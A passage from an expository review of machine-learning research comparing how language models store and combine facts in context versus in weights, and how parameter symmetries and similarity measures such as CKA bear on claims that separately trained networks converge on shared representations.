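Chlon and Huang offer a common measure for the two kinds of storage, the number of bits that a memory saves when the model has to predict the right answer. On average,

bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

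*Prior repair* is the help that even an irrelevant context can provide, for instance by showing the form of the answers. *Decoding loss* is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its memory would allow. A poor result from either kind of storage may therefore mean that the information is absent or that the model fails to use it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material in its prompt and through fine-tuning. One set described invented celebrities, giving the name before the description. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the whole set in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the set. Guessing among the four possible names would have scored 25%, so failing to link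 names to descriptions can't fully explain the result. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come after a description during training, whatever the question.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on a dataset whose facts supported one another. It described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names. Fine-tuning on it gave better-than-chance accuracy on reversed statements, probably because other sentences in the set pointed to the same conclusions. Prompting still gave better results on reversals and syllogisms, but it had hardly any advantage for categories that the training text mentioned only once. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model draw inferences from the material in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning text. With this addition, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrities, and better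 on several other tests. This showed that the weights could hold conclusions that ordinary fine-tuning had not derived.

Questions that combine two facts show a similar gap. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on two-step, or two-hop, questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", without letting them reason in writing. The memory test used only chains in which the model could answer each step separately. The context test supplied the chain's facts in the prompt under invented names, together with 16 decoy chains.

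At two hops, all three models answered 100% of questions from the prompt but only 37% to 64% from memory. At four hops, they answered 12% or less from memory, while Kimi still answered 81% from the prompt. The weights contained every individual fact, so the failures from memory are mainly decoding loss. One plausible cause is the order of the layers. Attention can read a fact from the prompt in any layer, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. When a question asks for a director's birth year, the model may identify the director only after the layers that store the birth year.

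Models also had trouble using facts held in context, with accuracy from the prompt falling to between 4% and 29% at six hops. When Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network of 50 to 60 points in the prompt, the same three models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. On the longest chains of facts, models did best when they could use both the prompt and their weights. With the facts in the prompt under their real names, accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, compared with 2% to 6% from the weights alone.

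### Facts written into attention or into MLPs

The type of weight that holds a fact may also affect whether a model can combine that fact with others. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote new facts into models that had been compressed to 4 bits per weight. This compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, and they call the range of values that round to the same level a cell. Their method moves each weight only within its cell during training, so rounding the weights again restores the published file. A separate file, which the owner can remove, holds the new knowledge.

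They wrote 291 real facts into Qwen3-1.7B, restricting the changes to different matrices, and asked 507 questions about single facts and 73 that required two:

| Matrices changed | Single facts recalled | Two-hop questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 79.8% | 1.4% |
| MLPs only | 90.0% | 13.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 9.2% |

The attention-only model answered about 1 in 73 two-hop questions, and the MLP-only model about 10 in 73. Weaker recall of individual facts does not explain this difference. If each model recalled the two facts independently, the attention-only model would know both about 64% of the time and the MLP-only model 81%, a much smaller gap. But the attention-only model also had fewer trainable parameters, about 26 million against 44 million, and the averages come from only three runs. The difference between the last two rows is within the variation between runs.

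Liu and colleagues do not establish why the facts in attention were so hard to combine. A lack of storage capacity in attention is an unlikely explanation, because *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found that small transformers with fewer MLP parameters and more attention parameters could still recall nearly every fact.

The facts written into the weights also became much more useful when a search added one relevant sentence to the prompt. The model then answered 96% of the two-hop questions, taking the first fact from the prompt and the second from its weights. The weights already held the second fact, and the model could use it once it had the first.

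For single facts, putting the right text in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. On 2,000 obscure facts, Qwen3-4B answered 16.4% correctly unaided, 89.8% after Liu and colleagues wrote the facts into its weights, and 98.8% with the relevant sentences in the prompt. When the facts were buried in longer paragraphs and the prompt contained the top five results of a keyword search, accuracy fell to 74.9%. It rose to 98.0% when the model was given the right paragraphs, so the drop came from the search rather than the model's use of its context.

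Liu and colleagues also tried *prefix tuning*, which leaves the weights alone and trains extra keys and values for attention. With this method, the model's recall on the 291-fact test was only 1.8%. They attribute this to where the method stores information, but ordinary prompts also store facts as keys and values. Their prefix had 3.67 million numbers, equivalent to 64 tokens of text in this model, and writing out 291 facts takes far more than 64 tokens.

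*Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, which wrote 50 two-step chains into a model with 124 million parameters. The model answered 26% of the two-step questions, but this score doesn't show whether it could combine facts. The paper concludes that it could not, because multiplying the success rates for the single steps predicts 25%, but a model that combined every pair of facts it knew would also score about 25%. A more useful comparison is with mismatched questions, which produced one of the answers written into the model 15% of the time, so some of the 26% is probably accidental.

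### What the equivalence says about location

For a single token, a change in activations can have the same effect as a change in weights, and vice versa. If an MLP's first matrix W receives activations a, changing W by ΔW affects the hidden units exactly as adding ΔW·a to their inputs would. An observer therefore cannot tell from one answer, or even from every activation after W, whether the information came from the context or from altered weights.

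This equivalence does not show that the model stores its context in its weights. Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because the hardware never computes it. Their formula also holds for an untrained network and for a prompt of random words, so it cannot be evidence that anything has been learned. It also does not show where the context would be stored. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and in principle changing only the final layer could reproduce the effect of the entire context, although rounding errors make this unreliable in practice. The smallest change to a given matrix is unique, but the equivalence does not determine which matrix to change.

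*Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) describes "plastic" transformers, for which the claim would be literally true. They have a mechanism, absent from standard transformers, that changes their weights as they process a text, and the changes persist as part of the model's state.

The two kinds of storage differ in whether the information remains available for later questions. If the program clears the text and the cache, the model can no longer name the Zorvan Tower's city. A fixed weight patch of the kind Mazzawi and colleagues calculated would still let it do so, at least for questions worded like the ones used to make the patch.

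## Why one function can have many weights and many internal geometries

A *parameter symmetry* is a change of weights that leaves a network's output the same for every input. One example is the earlier change to the two-weight network, from b = 2 and a = 0.5 to b = 4 and a = 0.25. If a symmetry can alter an internal property of a network, the function the network computes does not determine that property. Symmetries can alter weights and activations. Whether they also alter the relations among activations depends on the kind of layer and the relations in question.

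### Reordering, scaling and mixing hidden units

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the symmetries of common network parts. Two of them appear in a layer of two hidden units that use ReLU, a nonlinearity that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  y = 3h₁ + h₂

The input (3, 1) gives hidden activations (2, 4) and an output of 10. Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, gives activations (4, 2) and the same output. This swap is a permutation, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. The other symmetry is positive scaling. Doubling the weights into the first unit and halving its outgoing weight gives activations (4, 4) and an output of 1.5 · 4 + 4 = 10. Any positive factor c works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), but a negative factor fails because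 it flips the sign of z, so ReLU outputs zero for values it previously left unchanged.

Layers without a nonlinearity have far more freedom. Let h = Bx and y = Ah, and let M be any invertible matrix. Replacing B with MB and A with AM⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged:

y = AM⁻¹MBx = ABx

The activations change from h to Mh, so each new unit can be a mixture of all the old ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that basic attention has the same freedom, because a matching change to the keys can cancel an invertible change to the queries.

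For two activation patterns h and h′, the inner product after the change is

(Mh)·(Mh′) = hᵀMᵀMh′

This equals h·h′ for every pair only if MᵀM is the identity matrix, which is true of rotations and reflections but not of other matrices. Suppose that a linear layer responds to a dog with (2, 1), to a wolf with (3, 0) and to a cat with (1, 2). The table shows the inner products before and after two changes, the rotation [ 0.8, −0.6 ; 0.6, 0.8 ] and a doubling of the second unit:

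| Pair | Original | After the rotation | After doubling the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| dog–cat | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| wolf–cat | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rotation moves every pattern. The dog's pattern becomes (1, 2), which used to be the cat's, so a probe trained before the rotation would confuse the two animals. The rotation still leaves all three inner products unchanged. Doubling one unit instead moves the patterns less but makes the dog's pattern more similar to the cat's than to the wolf's.

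Every invertible M preserves some relations between activation patterns. A pattern halfway between two others stays halfway between them. If a linear probe has weights w, a probe with weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same scores on the new activations as the original gave on the old ones. A refitted probe can therefore recover everything the old one could, even when M changes distances and angles.

### What this means for single neurons

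Nonlinearities that act on each unit separately rule out most rotations. A change M before the nonlinearity σ is harmless if some matrix M′ afterwards can account for it, so that σ(Mz) = M′σ(z) for every z. The rotation above fails this test with ReLU. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), but if they are rotated first, it turns them into (1.4, 0) and (2, 0). The next layer then receives different numbers for the two inputs and could give both the same output only by ignoring the first unit.

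Other nonlinearities allow other changes. Tanh allows a unit's sign to flip, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Some specialised networks rescale the whole activation vector according to its length, which allows any rotation.

A claim that one unit stands for vowels means little in a purely linear layer, because a rotation could spread that role over all the units without affecting the output. A transformer's residual stream is close to this case, because the layers mostly read from it and write to it through matrices. The claim could be true in an MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

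In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this is usually true. Anthropic (2023) had argued the opposite, that neurons (another name for hidden units) are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata thinks this neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

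Cammarata also made a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, whereas Cammarata's 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi notes.

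Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that a neuron may have a different effect when other neurons are active too. The symmetry argument doesn't settle this, because it shows that neurons in an MLP could have fixed roles without showing that they do.

A network's function also does not always determine which inputs its units respond to. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that two networks can compute the same function with the fewest possible units and still not be reordered or rescaled versions of each other. One such network has the units ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), each with an outgoing weight of 1. Reversing the sign of all their incoming weights leaves the output unchanged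 for every input. The input (1, 2), for instance, gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 before the reversal and 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 after it. The unit that responded to positive values of x₁ now responds to negative ones, although it still switches on or off at x₁ = 0. With tanh and some other nonlinearities, the function does determine the response patterns in a network with the fewest possible units, apart from scaling and changes of sign.

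### Linear networks that fit the same data

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can fit its training data as well as possible. These weights can vary in more ways than M alone allows, because the first layer can also pass on information irrelevant to the task if the second layer ignores it or cancels it out. The hidden activations are then almost unconstrained. For a network that had learned to place items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The network still gave the right answers, but the inner products between its activations did not reflect the hierarchy. Conversely, changing only the second layer changes the function but not the hidden activations.

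Requiring the weights to be small removes most of this freedom. In the two-weight network, a·b must equal 1, and the sum of squared weights, a² + b², is 4.25 for the weights 0.5 and 2 but 16.06 for 0.25 and 4. Its smallest possible value is 2, when both weights are 1 or both are −1. The hidden activation then equals the input or its negative, and the product of any two activations is the same in both cases. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same inner products between activations, although the activations themselves may still be rotated or reflected.

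Minimising the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights also gives a unique set of inner products, but usually a different one. In the hierarchy task, this second set reflected the hierarchy, while the first reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities between inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different geometries, even if each geometry is the only one that minimises its network's chosen quantity.

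A need to withstand noise in the weights has a similar effect. If each weight in the two-weight network is off by a random amount with variance s², the average squared error for an input of 1 is

(a² + b²)s² + s⁴

This error is smallest when a² + b² is smallest. Noise in the input reaches the output multiplied by a·b, which is always 1, so its effect is the same for every pair of weights. More generally, noise in the weights causes the least error in solutions with small activations and output weights. Neither input noise nor accuracy on new data selects a unique geometry.

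The same group tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They rewrote trained networks in ways that did not change the output, for example by rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with no outgoing weights. When they added noise to the weights, the rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. They also made the hidden activations for 1,024 images look like a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. This result is weaker than the linear one, because the network's exact outputs could change and so could its labels for new images.

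### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

Theiss and colleagues provide the corresponding mathematics for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They call a hidden unit's list of activations across inputs a feature, and prove that all the symmetries they consider affect the activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by the inverses of these operations.

The effect on geometry follows from the fact that the inner product between two activation patterns is a sum over units:

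h·h′ = h₁h₁′ + h₂h₂′ + …

The terms from features that the function needs make up the *essential* geometry. The remaining terms, from units that have no outgoing weights or whose effects on the output cancel, make up the *auxiliary* geometry. Duplication and scaling change how much each term counts. ReLU networks related by these symmetries must each keep at least one unit for each essential boundary, but scaling can give the terms any positive weights.

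To see which solutions training finds, Theiss and colleagues ran gradient descent 1,000 times on ReLU networks with two hidden units. The task was XOR, in which the network must separate the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) from (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In 296 runs the error became almost zero, and these networks fell into six types, three in each of two families. One network from each family, rescaled to give round numbers, is

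diagonal:  y = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1

anti-diagonal:  y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1

Both give 1 when the two inputs have opposite signs and −1 when they have the same sign, but their hidden activations differ:

| Input | Diagonal network | Anti-diagonal network |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |
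| (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |

Across the six pairs of training inputs, the inner products in the two networks have a correlation of −0.03. The networks agree on all four training inputs, but for the input (0, 0) one gives −1 and the other gives 1. They therefore compute different functions, so this does not yet show that one function can have two geometries.

Adding a third unit, ReLU(3(x₁ + x₂ + 2)), to the diagonal network with an outgoing weight of zero leaves the output the same for every input, but it changes the internal geometry. The new inner products have a correlation of only 0.08 with the network's old ones, and of 0.99 with those of the anti-diagonal network, which computes a different function.

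Theiss and colleagues prove that wider networks can reach a wider range of geometries, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If no input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), a wide enough network can bring its inner products arbitrarily close to a perfect positive or negative correlation with any reference set, including one from brain recordings. They show that P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more hidden units than the function needs are enough, where P is the number of inputs compared. That is 44 extra units for 10 images but 499,499 for 1,000, so when many images are compared, a real network may have a narrower range of geometries than the limit suggests.

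Training is unlikely to produce a large unit that does nothing, and minimising the squared weights eliminates such units. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights (with its bias) have length p and its outgoing weights have length q, the function depends on the product pq. For a given product, p² + q² is smallest when p = q, so a unit that contributes more to the output also has larger activations. A unit that contributes nothing should have weights of zero. For each of the six XOR types, all the smallest-weight networks that compute its function have the same inner products, however many extra units are available.

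### Language models that give the same probabilities

In a language model, let f(x) be the last-layer activations for a text x, and let g(y) be the vector whose dot product with them gives token y's score before softmax. Suppose that two models with last layers of the same size give identical probabilities for every text and every token. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate an earlier theorem that their last layers are then related by

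f(x) = A f′(x)

for some invertible matrix A that is the same for every x. This is *linear identifiability*.

The theorem requires at least one of the models to satisfy a *diversity condition*. If the last layer has m units, there must be a reference text x₀ and m other texts for which the differences f(x) − f(x₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The same must be true of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for some reference token y₀ and m other tokens. The model therefore needs at least m + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units in its last layer, but an image classifier with 10 classes and 512 last-layer units has too few.

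The proof is short. Softmax gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If the two models assign the same probabilities to every token, the left-hand side is the same for both. The m token differences form the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other, so Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). The diversity condition makes L invertible, which gives f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

This is consistent with the XOR example, because the diversity condition excludes its extra unit. A unit without outgoing weights adds a dimension in which the token vectors never differ, and a duplicate unit adds one in which the activations never differ. Networks that meet the condition and give equal probabilities can still differ by an invertible linear transformation of their activations. Such a transformation preserves midpoints and what a refitted linear probe can read, but not necessarily distances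 or angles.

Real models never agree exactly, so it matters how we measure their disagreement. The usual measure, KL divergence, weights each outcome by its probability. Suppose one model, given a picture of a cat, assigns "dog" a probability of 0.001 and "truck" 0.0001, while another model swaps these two probabilities. They agree on "cat", and the KL divergence is about 0.002. If both small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, it would be about 0.000002, but the models would still disagree just as much about whether the picture is more like a dog or a truck.

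Nielsen and colleagues used this to construct pairs of models with very similar predictions and unrelated activations. In the two-dimensional version, the label vectors g(y) point in different directions, like the numbers on a clock face, and each input's activations point towards the vector for the correct label. The second model puts the labels in a different order around the circle. Lengthening the label vectors raises the probability both models give the correct label without changing the order. As the length grew from 3 to 18 in one simulation, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, a score that is 1 when one set of activations is a linear transformation of the other, stayed at or below 0.001.

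The same group found something similar in two image classifiers it trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional last layers. In one, trucks were between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1. The two classifiers therefore had similar performance and different geometry, but their predictions were not nearly identical.

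Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores before softmax, or logits, instead. If u(x) lists one model's scores, shifted so that they average zero, and u′(x) lists the other's, then

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

For the cat picture, ‖u − u′‖ is 3.26 however small the probabilities of "dog" and "truck" become. The paper proves that

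mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m·μ)

where μ is the variance of the scores in the least variable of the m directions that the last layer can produce. A small logit distance therefore guarantees nearly linear agreement, provided that the model makes real use of all m directions.

KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no probability is too small. In that case, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, where τ is the smallest probability either model assigns. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000. Even at that maximum, a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that d² is below about 2,300.

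The choice of measure had practical effects in *distillation*, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, students trained to minimise KL divergence from the teacher had a mean canonical correlation with it of 0.52, compared with about 0.76 for students trained to match its logits. Accuracy was similar, at 48% and 49%. In another experiment, the teacher was a bird classifier from which linear probes could also read attributes such as crest colour. Probes on the KL students did only slightly better than chance. Probes on students trained with a version of the logit distance did much better, though their accuracy was still 17 percentage points below that of probes on the teacher. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence.

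These theorems cover only the last layer. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to earlier layers, provided the rest of the network roughly preserves distances. Distances in the earlier layer then nearly match distances in the output, so two models with the same outputs can differ in that layer only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, plus a small error. It is hard to check whether a real network meets this condition.

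They also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch was 15% of the width of the activation space. The best linear map reduced this only to 13%, while matching the units one to one left a mismatch of 22%. The copies therefore had similar geometries, but their individual units matched less closely.

### What the function fixes and what training fixes

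The outputs of a diverse language model determine the linear relations in its last layer, but not which activation patterns are closest together. They determine even less about a hidden ReLU layer. If separately trained networks have similar distances between their activations, part of the explanation must be which weights training reaches, out of all those that give the same outputs. Training may penalise large weights, and gradient descent may lead to small ones even without a penalty.

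Theiss and colleagues prove that wider networks can have a greater variety of geometries, but their proof is about which weights are possible, not which ones training finds. When Nielsen and colleagues trained networks 16 to 256 units wide on artificial data, the wider ones ended up with more similar last layers.

Theiss and colleagues argue that a bigger model has more ways to compute any given function, so the number of solutions need not shrink as tasks get harder if the models also get bigger. This challenges a popular explanation for why large models are similar, which is that difficult tasks leave few possible solutions.

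Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks arranged colour samples in similar ways despite having different numbers of hidden units, but naming the colours correctly did not require this similarity. If one network had gained a few units with large activations but no outgoing weights, it would have named every colour as before, but the distances between its representations of the colours might no longer have matched those in the other networks.

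## Measuring the relations among activation patterns

To compare the relations among activation patterns in two networks, researchers have to reduce thousands of distances or inner products to one score. Every such score counts some differences between networks and ignores others. Researchers' conclusions about whether separately trained networks come to share relations therefore depend partly on which score they use, and several studies from 2026 disagree for this reason.

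### From activations to a score

Suppose n inputs pass through a network, and the activations at one layer form a matrix X with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The *representational similarity matrix* contains the inner product of every pair of rows:

K = XXᵀ / N

where N is the number of units. Neuroscientists often use correlations instead of inner products. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, explain why K is more than a convenient summary. In very wide networks that start from random weights, the effect of one training example on the output for another input depends on the similarity of their activations at each layer, multiplied by a matching similarity between their error slopes. These two sets of similarities are enough to predict the network's performance throughout training.

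A second network gives a matrix Y for the same inputs, possibly with a different number of columns, and its own similarity matrix L. Researchers usually subtract each network's average activation pattern first. *Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), then treats K and L as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

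CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The result runs from 0 to 1.

*Procrustes distance* turns one set of activations until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the remaining gap:

d = smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out that this distance depends on the overall size of the activations, while a related measure based on angles does not.

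*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* uses only the identity of the closest inputs. If A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in one network and B(i) is the same set in the other,

overlap = average over i of (number of inputs in both A(i) and B(i)) / k

The table lists the changes that each measure ignores, along with the canonical correlation from the previous section:

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Scaling all units equally | Any invertible linear map |
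|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matrix | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | only if both sets are first scaled to the same size | no |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean canonical correlation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A measure that ignores rotations, reflections and the scaling of single units must also ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation or reflection, then a separate scaling of each axis, then another rotation or reflection. Such a measure can become useless when there are at least as many units as inputs, because some linear map will then generally turn any set of activations into any other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites this result in arguing that a claim of convergence is neither true nor false until someone specifies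 which transformations to ignore.

### Three pictures, rotated and stretched

Suppose a layer with two units responds to pictures of a car, a bus and a boat with (1, 3), (4, −2) and (−5, −1). These patterns already average to zero. The rotation [ 0.8, −0.6 ; 0.6, 0.8 ] turns them into (−1, 3), (4.4, 0.8) and (−3.4, −3.8). Tripling the second unit's activations instead gives (1, 9), (4, −6) and (−5, −3).

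| | Original | After the rotation | After tripling the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance car–bus | 5.8 | 5.8 | 15.3 |
| Distance car–boat | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Distance bus–boat | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| CKA with the original | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Neighbour overlap with the original (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the stretched patterns, ⟨K, L⟩ is 3,528, ‖K‖ is 44.3 and ‖L‖ is 132.8 (leaving out the factor 1/N, which cancels), so CKA is 3,528 / 5,880 = 0.6. The stretch changes every picture's nearest neighbour. The car and the bus were closest to each other before it, and both are now closest to the boat.

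### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences would be different shadows of the same events.

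Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar activations, while the activations of weaker models varied. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models, and measured what fraction of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two kinds of model shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They left open whether 0.16 meant poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

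One reason they gave for convergence was that few representations can serve many tasks, the argument that Theiss and colleagues dispute. They also offered a proof for an idealised case. Some models learn by judging which observations occur together. With enough data, the inner product between the activations for observations a and b becomes

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding them together. The logarithm is zero when they co-occur as often as chance would predict and positive when they co-occur more often. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the pictures and the descriptions would have the same co-occurrence probabilities. An image model and a language model would then have the same similarity matrix, apart from a constant. Real data break this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, since a picture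 cannot easily convey a belief in free speech.

### How much similarity chance produces

The three-picture example shows why a raw score can mislead. There are six ways to pair the original patterns with the stretched ones, including wrong ones, such as matching the car with the boat. The average CKA across the six is 0.8, and the correct pairing has the lowest score, 0.6.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that chance similarity of this kind can imitate convergence. For unrelated random activations, CKA rises with the number of units per input, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models gain a further advantage, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and more pairs offer more chances of a high one. The remedy is *null calibration*. The researcher shuffles the pairing of inputs many times,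 repeats the whole procedure for each shuffle, including the search for the best layers, and finds the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. Then

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, whose chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of the models' width, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

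Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced much of the lost CKA trend to the search for the best layers. Chance CKA is high in layers whose activations spread over many directions, and the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that matches best. If that chance level grows with model size faster than the raw score, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families:

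| Family | Raw best-layer CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. This makes global convergence plausible again but does not establish it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and the trends depended on clipping extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

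Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers all the inputs and depends on the size of the distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects with the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. Their score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. It generally rose with model size even after calibration, which they took as evidence of convergence on a global scale. When they also required the lengths of shared links to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened.

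The tree captures less global structure than it seems to, however, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example with three pictures, it has no other links. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links shared by image and language models. Nearly all model pairs shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but these links showed no clear trend with size. The tree scores therefore mostly repeat the result for nearest neighbours.

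### Neighbours in larger test sets

Neighbour overlap depends on how many inputs are compared. Among 1,024 captioned pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, and it can be the nearest neighbour in both an image model and a language model because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption that names the same make of car.

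In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower figure is still far above chance, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. When the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the pool, the overlap between image and language models was stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

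Shi and colleagues agree that the overlap falls but attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger pool lie closer to the input. In their measurements, each doubling of the test set reduced overlap by about a third for image–language pairs, about 14% for pairs of image models, and less than 1% for copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting weights. Separately trained networks can therefore share relations even at a fine scale when their design and training data are the same. The evidence that images and text lead to the same fine-scale relations is much weaker.

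On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions improved agreement between image and language models only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement was 83–92% as high as agreement among image models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by a rank correlation of all the distances. Within single categories, the same correlation reached 77–85%, so the disagreement is not simply a matter of fine details.

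The trend for more capable language models to overlap more with image models may also be ending. Among language models that beat the 2024 study's best one on at least one benchmark, overlap no longer rose with scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, though it partly did with scores on commonsense and text prediction.

### Language statistics as a source of shared relations

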